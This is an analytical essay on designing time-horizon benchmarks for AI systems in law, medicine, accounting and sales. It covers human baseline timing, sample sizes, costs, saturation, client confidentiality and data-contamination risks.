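Suppose four lawyers attempt a contract review. Two succeed, in two and three hours, and two give up after six. The failures are censored attempts: they show that these two lawyers needed more than six hours, but not how much more. Three reasonable methods give very different human times:

| Method | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes | 2.4 hours | The typical time of a lawyer who succeeds |
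| The same, divided by the success rate of one half | 4.9 hours | The work needed per successful review, if failed attempts took as long as successful ones |
| Failures treated as censored, with a constant success rate | 8.5 hours | The average time to finish if nobody gave up |

METR uses the first method. The second is a rough correction, and it falls short here because the failures took much longer than the successes.

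The third assumes that a lawyer who hasn't finished always has the same chance of finishing in the next minute, however long the work has already taken. Call this constant rate $r$ per hour. The four lawyers worked $2+3+6+6=17$ hours in total and finished twice, so the likelihood of the results is

$$L(r) = r^2 e^{-17r}$$

This is highest when $r$ is 2/17, which gives an average time of 17/2, or 8.5 hours. Even without any assumption, 8.5 hours is the total time the lawyers spent divided by the number of successful reviews, so it is the relevant figure for someone who also has to pay for the failures.

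The 8.5-hour figure is an ordinary average, so it isn't the right one for METR's success curve, which uses geometric means. Switching to ordinary averages would lengthen METR's human times by about 25% even without counting failures. Under the constant-rate assumption, the geometric mean in the example is 4.8 hours. That assumption is doubtful, since a lawyer who is stuck after six hours may be less likely to finish in the seventh. But if lawyers' times vary as much as those of METR's baseliners and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the geometric mean is almost the same, at 5.1 hours. Counting the failures therefore roughly doubles the human time, from 2.4 hours to about five.

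Whether to count the failed attempts depends on why the lawyers gave up. If both had never seen this kind of contract, they were the wrong people to time, and 2.4 hours is the better figure. If they were qualified and found the work too hard, leaving them out makes the task look easier than it is. METR leaves out failures partly because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter, especially long ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

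ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47% in METR's data, which is a smaller effect than in the example but still large. Counting failures can also change the slope. Suppose a suite's recorded times run from one hour to 16, which is four doublings, and its slope is 0.6. If counting failures raises the estimate for the 16-hour tasks to 32 hours and leaves the one-hour tasks unchanged, the same fall in AI success covers five doublings, and the slope drops to 0.48.

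Professional suites will also have failures that the professional doesn't notice. With no program to check the work, a lawyer may hand in a review after three hours, satisfied with it, and learn a week later that it missed a termination clause. Treating this as a censored attempt at three hours is questionable, because the lawyer had stopped trying. The team could return the review once with the grader's comments and time the correction, but then the AI system should get the same second chance. It is simpler to exclude such attempts from the human time and publish how often they happen. If only half of qualified lawyers produce an acceptable review, an AI system that succeeds half the time does as well as they do.

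Baseliners who stop early should give their reason straight away. Before seeing any AI results, the team should decide which reasons disqualify an attempt. The time limit should be at least three times the expected duration, so that few attempts end only because time ran out.

### Measured and estimated times

Timing every task several times is too expensive for most suites. METR typically collected about four attempts per task, according to Fithian and Nguyen, and used an expert's estimate of the time for 29% of its 228 tasks. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, most of which have no time from a successful human attempt.

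Timing one person's attempt at a task is only somewhat more accurate than asking an expert to estimate the task's length. METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, compared with a factor of four for researchers' estimates. Repeated timing improves accuracy more. On METR's figures, the geometric mean of four successful attempts should be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time.

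Averaging several experts' estimates won't help as much if they all make the same mistake. Kwa and colleagues found a large shared error in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs that annotators had sorted by expected duration:

| Annotators' estimate | Value used for the estimate | Average measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (4 tasks timed) | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
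| 1 to 4 hours (2 tasks timed) | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |

The annotators estimated times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, whereas METR timed people new to it, so much of the gap may come from familiarity with the code. The gap still distorted the trend in time horizons. Weak models mostly pass short tasks, and the low estimates for those tasks made these models' horizons far too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of less than one minute on SWE-bench Verified and over six minutes on METR's suite, while the stronger o1 model had similar horizons on both. As a result, horizons appeared to double every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models of the same period.

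Individual estimates can also be inconsistent. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 hours for the hard version.

Outside software, the best evidence is still APEX-Agents, where lawyers, bankers and consultants overestimated the time needed for the average task by 24%. The SWE-bench annotators underestimated task times, so no standard correction will work everywhere, and each profession needs its own comparison of estimated and actual times. A team could time a random third of its tasks, including some of the longest, and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest.

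Estimates of human time are less of a problem for measuring growth rates. *WeirdML time horizons* used an AI model's estimates for a machine-learning benchmark and found that horizons doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's seven. The two trends cover different periods, though, which weakens this support. In a comment on Transformer, the news site that carried the article, Witkin also argues that agreement between benchmarks proves little when many of them rely on annotators' guesses.

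Random errors in time estimates can distort horizons even when the estimates are right on average. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many that somebody overestimated, which makes the best models' horizons too long. METR's rough correction for this lowers those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Counting failed attempts lengthens horizons by a similar amount, so the two corrections might nearly cancel.

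Random error in the human times is a modest problem. Witkin argues that METR's error bars ignore this uncertainty and would be enormous if they included it, but when ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals became only 14% wider. An error shared across the human times is far more serious, because it can change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 and resampling cannot reveal it.

### What a suite should publish

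METR's critics have had to reconstruct much of this from appendices and partial data. A professional suite can publish the following without revealing its tasks or its baseliners' names:

- **Every attempt, including failures:** an anonymous code for the baseliner, the working time, the elapsed time, the result and the reason for stopping. The codes let analysts allow for the same person having done several tasks.
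- **The source of each task's human time:** whether it is measured or estimated, how many successes it comes from, and how the estimates compared with measured times where the team has both.
- **The baseliners:** their qualifications and seniority, how the team found them and assigned their tasks, and how much faster people became once they knew the client.
- **The working conditions:** the pay scheme, time limit and permitted tools, the rule on AI, and the number of attempts discarded for breaking it.
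- **The horizon calculated twice:** once from successful attempts alone and once with failures treated as censored, both with error bars that include the uncertainty in the human times.

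## How many tasks are needed, and what do they cost?

A suite of 100 tasks lasting up to 40 hours, with three timed attempts at each, takes 3,675 hours of professionals' time. Writing, checking and grading raise the total to roughly 8,200 hours, or about \$1.2 million for a suite in law. If AI success falls as steeply with task length as it does in software, a suite of this size can measure the 50% horizon to within a factor of about two. If the slope is only METR's minimum of 0.25 per doubling of task length, the same accuracy requires four times as many tasks.

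### What fixes the size

A task gives little information about a system that is almost certain to pass or fail it. If the chance of success is $p$, the information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a 50% chance and about 0.01 at 99%. One task near a system's horizon is therefore worth about 25 tasks that it nearly always passes. Let $W$ be the sum of $p(1-p)$ over all the tasks. If the slope $s$ is known, the 95% interval for the horizon $h$ runs from $h/f$ to $h \times f$, where

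$$f = 2^{\,1.96/(s\sqrt{W})}$$

Take a suite with 20 tasks at each of five lengths (15 minutes, 1, 4, 16 and 40 hours) and a system with a four-hour horizon:

| Slope per doubling | 95% interval from 100 tasks | Tasks needed for the accuracy in the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (METR's software average) | 2.3 to 7.1 hours | 100 |
| 0.25 (METR's minimum) | 1.3 to 12.6 hours | 400 |
| 0.15 (Anthropic's business data) | 38 minutes to 25 hours | About 1,050 |

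With a hundred tasks, a team can also measure the slope to within about 0.2. That is enough to show that a slope of 0.6 is above METR's minimum, but a true slope of 0.25 could be measured as anything from about 0.1 to 0.4. A team could therefore pay for the whole suite and still not know whether a horizon makes sense in its profession. A cheap pilot with tasks of up to four hours would give an early warning.

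The intervals in the table are too narrow because they assume that the tasks are unrelated. They count each task once, however often the system attempts it, because repeated attempts at the same task mostly give the same result. METR (2026) also adjusts for similarity between tasks. It sorts its tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. In APEX-Agents, about 14.5 tasks share each project's files. If each project were a family, a hundred tasks built from seven such projects would count as only 26 unrelated tasks. This adjustment is probably too large, since two tasks for the same client can have little else in common, but sharing files between tasks does reduce accuracy somewhat.

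METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that the best models' horizons moved through during 2025. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed around 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. With so few tasks, a developer who trains a model on one or two of the topics they cover can lengthen its horizon noticeably, even by accident.

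Adding long tasks made METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more precise. When METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Measuring horizons at high reliability takes many more tasks. One of the time-horizon method's main authors estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band. If a system fails 1% of the time, 20 tasks have an 82% chance of showing no failures, while 300 should show about three. Almost none of the tasks can be broken. If 2% are, no system can score above 98%, so every system's 99% horizon comes out as zero.

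Collecting human times for such a measurement could still be affordable, because the tasks that a system passes 99% of the time are very short. Timing three people on each of 300 fifteen-minute tasks takes 225 hours. It would be much harder to find 300 short tasks that really differ from one another and to grade them almost without error.

Even 80% horizons depend heavily on the statistical model when tasks are scarce. METR often got longer 80% horizons when it fitted alternative curves. By contrast, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post that models how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length, concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

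### A budget for one profession

The longest tasks dominate the cost of timing people:

| Human time | Hours for 20 tasks, three attempts each | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 | 0.4% |
| 1 hour | 60 | 2% |
| 4 hours | 240 | 7% |
| 16 hours | 960 | 26% |
| 40 hours | 2,400 | 65% |
| **Total** | **3,675** | |

This assumes that failed attempts last as long as successful ones. If baseliners are allowed to work for up to three times the expected duration, the total could be considerably higher.

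The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2024 at about \$73 an hour for lawyers, \$39 for accountants and auditors, and at least \$115 for physicians. Sales representatives who sell to other businesses earned roughly \$30 to \$50, depending on the product.

Contractors charge more per hour than employees earn, because they pay for their own insurance and have unpaid time between jobs. METR's job advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers* gives a base rate of \$100 an hour. If four people attempt each task and two succeed, bonuses bring the average to about \$150 an hour, more than twice the median wage of a US software developer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR also assumed \$150 an hour when it calculated the cost of skilled work on speeding up AI training. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, said in late 2025 that its experts earned more than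 \$85 an hour on average. For all four professions, twice the profession's median wage is a reasonable planning rate.

Some developers pay far less. *ABC-Bench* (2026) paid biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience \$200 for each task they finished within a five-hour limit, or \$40 an hour for anyone who needed the full five hours. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* estimates that one attempt at each of its 110 office tasks would cost \$4,950, at three hours per task and \$15 an hour. Hiring lawyers for the same number of hours at twice their median wage would cost about \$48,000.

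Timing is less than half of the work. The other figures in this budget are planning assumptions, with the case files modelled on APEX-Agents:

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Timed attempts | Three for each of 100 tasks | 3,675 |
| Case files | Seven projects, each taking four people 7.5 days | 1,680 |
| Model answers | One per task, taking the full human time | 1,225 |
| Requests and rubrics | Five hours per task | 500 |
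| Review by a second expert | Four hours per task | 400 |
| Grading the timed attempts | Two graders, each taking 10% of the human time | 735 |
| **Total** | | **8,215** |

Experts then have to grade the AI systems' work. If each system attempts every task six times, and one expert spends 10% as long grading each result as a human takes to do the task, grading takes another 735 hours per system. Grading five systems this way would take as long as all the timed human attempts, which is why most developers use model judges.

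| Profession | Planning rate per hour | Timed attempts | Whole suite | Expert grading of each AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | \$146 | \$537,000 | \$1.2 million | \$107,000 |
| Physicians | At least \$230 | \$845,000 | \$1.9 million | \$169,000 |
| Accountants | \$78 | \$287,000 | \$640,000 | \$57,000 |
| Sales representatives | \$80 | \$294,000 | \$660,000 | \$59,000 |

These totals leave out project managers, software and database licences, and any paid preparation, which can be a significant expense. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgment, paid each of its 24 experts for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before they started.

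Running the AI systems is usually cheap by comparison. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports costs of \$0.08 to \$32 per task on a set of software repairs. Even at \$32, 600 runs would cost less than \$20,000. But long tasks can cost much more. METR let models use up to \$10,000 of computing in its test on speeding up AI training.

The timed attempts in this budget take 45% more hours than the 2,529 that Kwa and colleagues used for METR's first suite. HCAST reports 563 attempts totalling more than 1,500 hours, and RE-Bench reports 71 attempts of eight hours each. One nonprofit, METR, has therefore already done work on a comparable scale, but it had no 40-hour tasks and used a program to grade almost everything.

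### Saturation

A suite is saturated when the best systems pass nearly all its tasks. It can then show that a system is good without measuring how good. By early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged software suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra counted 19 tasks longer than eight hours in the suite, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

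When a model is near a suite's ceiling, a few tasks can determine the result. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. METR traced nearly all of the drop to the suite's five RE-Bench tasks. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%.

The 100-task professional suite would lose its accuracy in the same way. With a slope of 0.6, the intervals would be:

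| True horizon | Share of the suite passed | Interval, slope fitted for each system | Interval, slope already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 51% | 2.3 to 7.1 hours | 2.3 to 7.1 hours |
| 40 hours | 80% | 17 to 93 hours | 21 to 76 hours |
| 160 hours | 92% | 22 to 1,150 hours | 67 to 380 hours |

The last column shows how much a team can gain by fitting one common slope to all the systems it has tested. In METR's data, a common slope also predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did. But it can't make estimates from a saturated suite reliable, because those estimates depend on the slope staying the same beyond the longest task.

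The suite is useful only until it saturates, so its cost per useful year depends on how soon that happens. Suppose horizons in law doubled every four months, roughly the recent pace in software. If the best system had a two-hour horizon when the suite was ready, it would reach 40 hours after about 17 months, and the \$1.2 million suite would have cost about \$0.8 million per useful year. If the best system started at 16 hours, the suite would last about five months, at \$2.7 million per useful year. Progress in law could be slower than in software, but nobody has measured it.

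Each extension of the suite costs more than the last. Timing three lawyers on each of 20 new 80-hour tasks takes 4,800 hours, more than all the original timing, and keeps the suite useful for about four more months. Doubling the task length again doubles the hours. METR has already run into this problem with software tasks. In March 2026 Cotra, who works there, doubted that her colleagues could create tasks long enough to measure the best systems through the end of the year. METR estimated how long people would take on the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November.

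### Ways to spend less

**The longest tasks can be built later.** Dropping the short tasks saves almost no timing work, but halving the number of 40-hour tasks saves 1,200 hours. That halving barely changes the interval around the estimate for a system with a four-hour horizon. For a system with a 40-hour horizon, the interval widens from a factor of 2.3 either way to 2.9. A team can therefore start with ten 40-hour tasks and add more when systems begin to pass the 16-hour ones. The risk is that systems improve faster than the team can write and time new tasks.

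**Timing people on a random third of the tasks** cuts 3,675 hours to about 1,225. The team asks experts to estimate the length of every task, then corrects the estimates using the timed tasks. Vidgen and colleagues timed one person on each of 96 tasks, which took only about 130 hours. If estimates and times vary as much as METR's do, 33 timed tasks would determine a single correction for the whole suite to within a factor of about 1.5. Seven timed tasks in one length band would determine that band's correction only to within a factor of 2.3. The method can therefore correct an error that affects all tasks equally, but if experts underestimated only the longest tasks, it could easily miss that error, which would distort the slope.

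**Cutting attempts per task from three to two** also saves 1,225 hours. But about half of the attempts at longer tasks in METR's data failed, and at that rate the cut would raise the share of tasks without a successful time from one in eight to one in four. Vidgen and colleagues had to correct 10% of the tasks they timed, so it makes sense to run one attempt at every task and fix any faults it reveals before paying for the rest.

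**Stopping attempts early** saves less than it seems to. Suppose the typical lawyer needs 40 hours for a task, and lawyers' times vary as much as those of METR's baseliners. If the team stops everyone at 20 hours, only 19% will have finished, and the team pays for about 100 hours of work per finished attempt, compared with 54 if everyone continues to the end. The unfinished attempts still show that the task takes more than 20 hours, but estimating a human time from them requires assuming how the remaining times are distributed.

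**Long tasks can be split into stages.** A 40-hour audit task could become five eight-hour tasks, each starting from a correct version of the previous stage. Baseliners are easier to find for a day than for a week, and the team can time a sample of the stages. But splitting the task removes the effect of the AI system's earlier mistakes on later stages. If the system passes each stage 80% of the time, multiplying the five pass rates gives an estimated 33% chance of completing the whole audit. The true chance could be higher if the system notices and repairs its errors, or lower if a small error that passes one stage ruins a later one.

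How much this matters depends on the work. Cotra suspects that many projects lasting months are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, although dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. Audit firms already divide their work among staff, so dividing an audit into stages is realistic. A legal brief whose argument changes as the research proceeds is much harder to split.

**Evaluators can run each AI system on fewer tasks.** Ndzomga tested this on eight benchmarks, covering areas such as coding and customer service. The method keeps only tasks whose pass rate $p$ among earlier systems was between 30% and 70%, where $p(1-p)$ is largest. This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and still ranked systems well. In the hardest test, it put about 90% of pairs of systems in the right order. It was much less reliable at predicting the systems' actual scores, which a time horizon depends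 on.

For a professional suite, a cut of that size would save roughly 320 to 510 hours of expert grading per system, but it wouldn't reduce the work of timing professionals on the tasks. Such a cut also requires enough tasks of medium difficulty. One coding benchmark had only four such tasks, and a suite like DAYJOB, where the median configuration passes under 3% of tasks, might have hardly any.

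*BRIDGE* (2026) infers human times from AI results. It uses item-response theory to estimate task difficulty, then converts difficulty into human time using tasks whose times are known. Its estimated horizons double about every six months, close to METR's original figure. If the conversion worked in law or medicine, a team could skip most of the timing. But the method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and Nguyen and Fithian found that this fails between two and 30 minutes even in software. A team building a new professional suite has to test that relation before relying on it.

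## How can a suite be realistic when the files are confidential?

The most realistic files for a professional suite are usually ones that professionals aren't allowed to share. Removing names often isn't enough, because a lawyer can still breach confidentiality by telling an anonymous story if a listener could guess who the client is. The most practical answer is to build the main suite from invented files and to test AI systems on a smaller set of real files inside law firms and hospitals. The real files are needed because nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether invented files favour AI.

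### What lawyers may reveal

US states set their own rules for lawyers, mostly based on the American Bar Association's model rules. Model Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers to reveal information about their work for a client unless the client gives informed consent, the work itself requires it, or a listed exception applies. The association's *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (2024), or Formal Opinion 511, explains that this duty covers information from any source, including the client's identity and even transcripts of public hearings. The duty continues after the lawyer stops acting for the client. A lawyer may discuss a hypothetical case only if listeners are unlikely to work out the client or the situation.

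The opinion concerns email discussion lists, but it applies the same principles whenever lawyers describe their work to people outside their firm, which would include turning an old case into a task. Unusual facts, press coverage and a small legal community all raise the risk. In-house lawyers face the highest risk because they have only one client. Vidgen and colleagues report that some of the experts behind APEX-Agents were corporate lawyers at large companies. Suite builders who recruit such lawyers should have them change the facts of a matter as well as the names.

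Some states allow disclosures that the model rule doesn't. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information*, for example, lets lawyers reveal unprivileged information if they reasonably believe this won't embarrass or harm the client and the client hasn't asked them to keep it secret.

Privilege is a separate protection that stops courts and opponents from obtaining confidential communications in which a client seeks or gets legal advice. The client can lose it by sharing them with an outsider. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a fraud defendant had used Claude to write about 31 documents on his possible defence. The judge ruled that privilege didn't cover them, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties. If the defendant had typed in privileged advice from his lawyers, he had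 waived the privilege in that advice.

Courts have not settled the question. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts the New York ruling with a Michigan ruling on work-product protection, which covers material people prepare for a lawsuit. The federal court in Michigan held that using ChatGPT did not waive the protection, because AI programs are "tools, not persons". The New York ruling concerned a public chatbot, so a court might view a private system under a strict contract more favorably.

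A waiver can even extend to documents that nobody shared. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a), reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)*, allows this only if the waiver was intentional and the shared and unshared documents concern the same subject and ought in fairness to be considered together. But this limit applies only to disclosures in federal proceedings or to federal agencies, so a firm might have more protection if it gave files to a federal testing body than to a university.

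The bar association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) requires informed consent before a lawyer enters client information into an AI tool that learns from its users' inputs. A standard sentence in the engagement letter doesn't count as consent. Courts have begun to impose similar conditions on material that the parties to a lawsuit exchange. *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery* (Smith, 2026) reports that one court barred the parties from uploading confidential data unless the AI provider's contract forbids training on it.

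### Health records

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to most healthcare providers, to insurers and to companies that handle records for them. They may share a record freely once there is no reasonable basis to think it could identify the patient. The regulation, in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, gives two routes to that point:

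- **Removing 18 kinds of identifier.** These include names, phone numbers and all dates except the year, for the patient and for relatives, employers and household members. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the rest could identify the patient.
- **An expert's determination.** A person with suitable statistical experience concludes that the risk of identification is very small, and documents the analysis.

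For research, a hospital can also share a "limited data set", which keeps more detail. Recipients must sign an agreement on how they will use it and promise not to identify or contact the patients.

| Detail in the chart | After removing the 18 identifiers | Limited data set |
|---|---|---|
| Names, phone numbers, record numbers | Removed | Removed |
| Dates of admission, surgery and discharge | Year only | Full dates |
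| Home address | State, and usually three digits of the ZIP code | Town, state and full ZIP code |
| Age of a 93-year-old | "90 or older" | 93 |
| Publication | Allowed | Not allowed |

Removing dates from a chart can ruin a medical task. Suppose a patient develops a fever ten days after surgery and three days after starting a new drug. If the chart gives only the year for all three events, neither a doctor nor an AI system can tell whether the wound or the drug is the more likely cause. An expert may approve a version that shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals. A limited data set keeps the true dates, but an AI provider that receives it on the researchers' behalf must accept the same restrictions as the researchers.

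European law has no list of identifiers whose removal makes a record anonymous. Under the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the EDPB, the board of EU data-protection regulators, the test is whether the data relate to a person whom someone could identify. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the answer depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with them. So the same patient chart could be anonymous for a distant research team but personal data for the hospital.

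This helps hospitals share charts privately more than it helps anyone publish them, because a patient's neighbour might download a public suite. The details could still change. Public consultation on the draft guidelines ran until October 30 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The EU is also revising the underlying law, although White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments want to keep the current definition of personal data.

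### Accounting and sales

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants forbids members in public practice to disclose confidential client information without the client's specific consent. Tax work has stricter rules. Section 7216 of the US tax code makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, for a preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's tax information or use it for anything except preparing returns. The law has exceptions, but because it restricts use as well as disclosure, an accounting firm may need its clients' written consent to test an AI system on old returns, even if the files never leave its office.

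Salespeople have no comparable professional duty, but their employers' contracts with customers often forbid disclosure. A price list or customer database also stops being a trade secret once the company publishes it, and European data-protection law covers the names and work email addresses of the customers' staff.

### When consent is enough

Consent removes most of these barriers. A lawyer's client can give informed consent, a patient can sign a HIPAA authorisation, and a taxpayer can sign a form that states what the preparer will disclose, to whom and why. A lawyer usually can't treat a client's silence as consent, and ordinarily has to explain the risks and alternatives before the client agrees.

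But one person's consent rarely covers a whole file. A contract negotiation contains the other side's confidential terms, and a patient's chart may describe relatives. A client who agrees to publish privileged advice also makes it available to every future opponent, so lawyers should ask only about matters that have closed for good. The people who agree are also probably not typical. A company may release a routine lease but withhold the files from a dispute that took three lawyers a year. In that case, the suite's long tasks will be unusually tidy.

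### Public records

Some real professional documents are public. CUAD, a contract-review benchmark, uses 510 commercial contracts that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. FinanceBench contains questions about company filings, and Multi-LexSum involves summarizing civil-rights lawsuits from the court documents, which often run to more than 200 pages per case.

These documents are real and cost almost nothing to obtain, but they are mostly finished products. A filed contract contains the final wording but not the client's instructions, the earlier drafts or the email explaining which risks the client will accept. AI systems may also have seen the documents in training, along with news reports of how the lawsuit ended. Choosing cases newer than a model's training data avoids this problem for that model, but later models may have trained on those cases too.

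The lawyers who handled a case are the wrong people to write a task about it, because their duty of confidentiality covers even the public documents. A lawyer with no connection to the case can use those documents. In Europe, data-protection law still applies to personal data copied from a public website. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) make this point about training data, not test data, and advise developers to consider synthetic data first.

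### De-identified records

MIMIC, a database from a Boston hospital, contains the de-identified records of many thousands of emergency and intensive-care patients. Researchers can get access after training in data protection and signing a use agreement. Hager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*, used it to build 2,400 cases of abdominal conditions such as appendicitis. The agreement did not let them send records to outside AI companies, so they tested only open models they could run themselves.

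The notes in MIMIC keep the abbreviations, repetition and contradictions of real charts, which are hard to invent. They lose realism mainly because blanks replace names and places, and shifted dates hide which guidelines or drug warnings applied at the time. A suite built from one hospital's sickest patients also represents little of a family doctor's work.

De-identified text carries some risk too, which HHS, the US health department, describes as very small but not zero under either HIPAA route. Evidence on how well AI can identify people is changing fast. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) found that language models could often name the subject of a Wikipedia article when the name was hidden, but mostly failed with anonymised Swiss court decisions. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that matched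 up to 68% of anonymous online profiles to the right person, where older methods matched almost none. One in ten of the matches it made was wrong.

The 68% figure doesn't carry over to medical records, because online profiles contain more hobbies and opinions than a discharge summary does. Still, the result means that an expert's determination from a few years ago may be out of date. The IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, also warns that AI may identify clients from information that looks anonymous to a person. Nobody can recall a suite after thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a hospital can revoke access to a restricted database.

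### Invented files and rebuilt cases

Most recent suites use no real files. The files in APEX-Agents come from projects that its experts simulated, using scenarios that drew on the experts' past work. Of the 33 projects, 22 involve only fictional organisations, nine put real companies in fictional situations, and two mix real and fictional companies. Using real companies provides genuine accounts and share prices, but an AI system may have learned facts about them that contradict the scenario or give away an answer.

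The files in DAYJOB also appear to be invented, and its builders deliberately made them messy. In one task from Finley and colleagues, seven of the nine PDFs are irrelevant administrative forms. In another, a bank memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but a later chat message from the finance chief, supplied only as a screenshot, raises it to 5.25%. Other folders contain fire-drill records or a site evaluation seven years out of date.

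For sales, researchers at Salesforce built CRMArena-Pro, which fills a working customer database with synthetic companies, contacts and deals. The database is easy to enlarge because a program can generate thousands of records. But records from one generator tend to follow its rules, whereas real salespeople leave fields empty, enter the same customer twice and record the reason for a lost deal as "other".

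GDPval's task writers rebuilt pieces of their own past work without identifiable personal information. People who rebuild a job this way remember the request, the important documents and the result, but tend to forget the files that turned out not to matter. This may be one reason GDPval's public tasks come with so few files. For lawyers, rebuilding past work is also the method closest to the "war stories" that Formal Opinion 511 restricts, so a second lawyer who knows the local market should read each rebuilt case and try to guess the client.

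### Are synthetic files easier?

Low scores on DAYJOB and APEX-Agents show that invented files can be hard for AI, but not that they are hard in the same way as real ones. A writer who plants one contradiction usually makes everything else consistent, whereas a real file may contain dozens of small contradictions that don't matter. A system could handle planted contradictions well and still do badly on a real file, or the reverse. Hager and colleagues found that models with good medical exam scores diagnosed MIMIC patients less accurately than doctors did, but exam questions differ from charts in many ways besides realism, and those models are now very old.

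Easier files don't distort a time horizon if they reduce the work by the same proportion for people and AI systems. Suppose a real contract dispute takes a lawyer eight hours and a tidied version takes four. A system with a five-hour horizon and a success curve with a slope of 0.6 should pass 40% of tasks like the real one and 55% of those like the tidied one. Both scores fit the same curve, so the horizon doesn't change. If the system passes 75% of the tidied tasks instead, tidying has helped the system more than the lawyer, and the horizon measured on tidied files will be too long.

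An experiment could test whether invented files are a fair substitute for real ones. Experts inside a law firm or hospital would choose 100 real files and write an invented counterpart for each, with the same request and the same underlying problem. Different professionals would be timed on the two versions, and the AI system would attempt both. If the AI succeeded on one version and failed on the other in a third of the pairs, the margin of error on the gap in success rates would be about 11 percentage points, so the experiment could detect a large bias but not a small one.

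### Testing inside the institution

A suite can use the most realistic files without releasing them. A hospital can run an AI system on its own computers, or under a contract that stops the provider from keeping data, then have its own staff grade the results and release only the scores. MedHELM, a large medical benchmark from Stanford, does this in part. Some of its tests use Stanford patients' records that outsiders can't download, and the researchers run the models in the university's secure systems.

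Confidentiality rules still apply when the files stay inside the institution. HIPAA generally bars hospitals from using an entire medical record unless they can specifically justify it, so a task that depends on finding one fact in a huge chart needs a written reason for using the whole chart. A study meant for publication usually counts as research, which requires each patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

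Timing people is also harder, because the baseliners have to be staff with permission to see the files. A doctor from another ward or a lawyer from another office won't know the patient or client, but will know the institution's templates and habits. They will probably finish faster than a freelancer would, which makes the AI system's measured horizon shorter.

Results from different institutions are difficult to compare. If a system passes 60% of tasks at one hospital and 45% at another, the second hospital may have harder cases. Every institution should therefore add a shared set of about 20 invented tasks to its own, and give them to both its staff and the AI system. Differences on the shared tasks would indicate stricter grading or a different setup, and any remaining gap would come mainly from the cases. Before seeing the scores, institutions should also agree to publish them, since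 a hospital that has just bought a system has little reason to report poor results.

### Public tasks and secret tasks

Publishing a suite's tasks creates a problem even when they contain no confidential information, because they can end up in the data that developers use to train new models. The APEX-Agents release includes model answers for all 480 tasks, and DAYJOB's includes the rubrics for its 100 public tasks. A model trained on those rubrics could learn where the errors are that it is supposed to find itself. For example, one DAYJOB rubric requires the AI system to notice that a share price in South African cents was entered as rand, which inflates a fund's holding by about \$25.7 million.

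A small leak can noticeably distort a horizon. If a model has memorised the answers to 10% of the tasks at every length, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time rises by 29% with a slope of 0.6, and by 86% with METR's minimum slope of 0.25.

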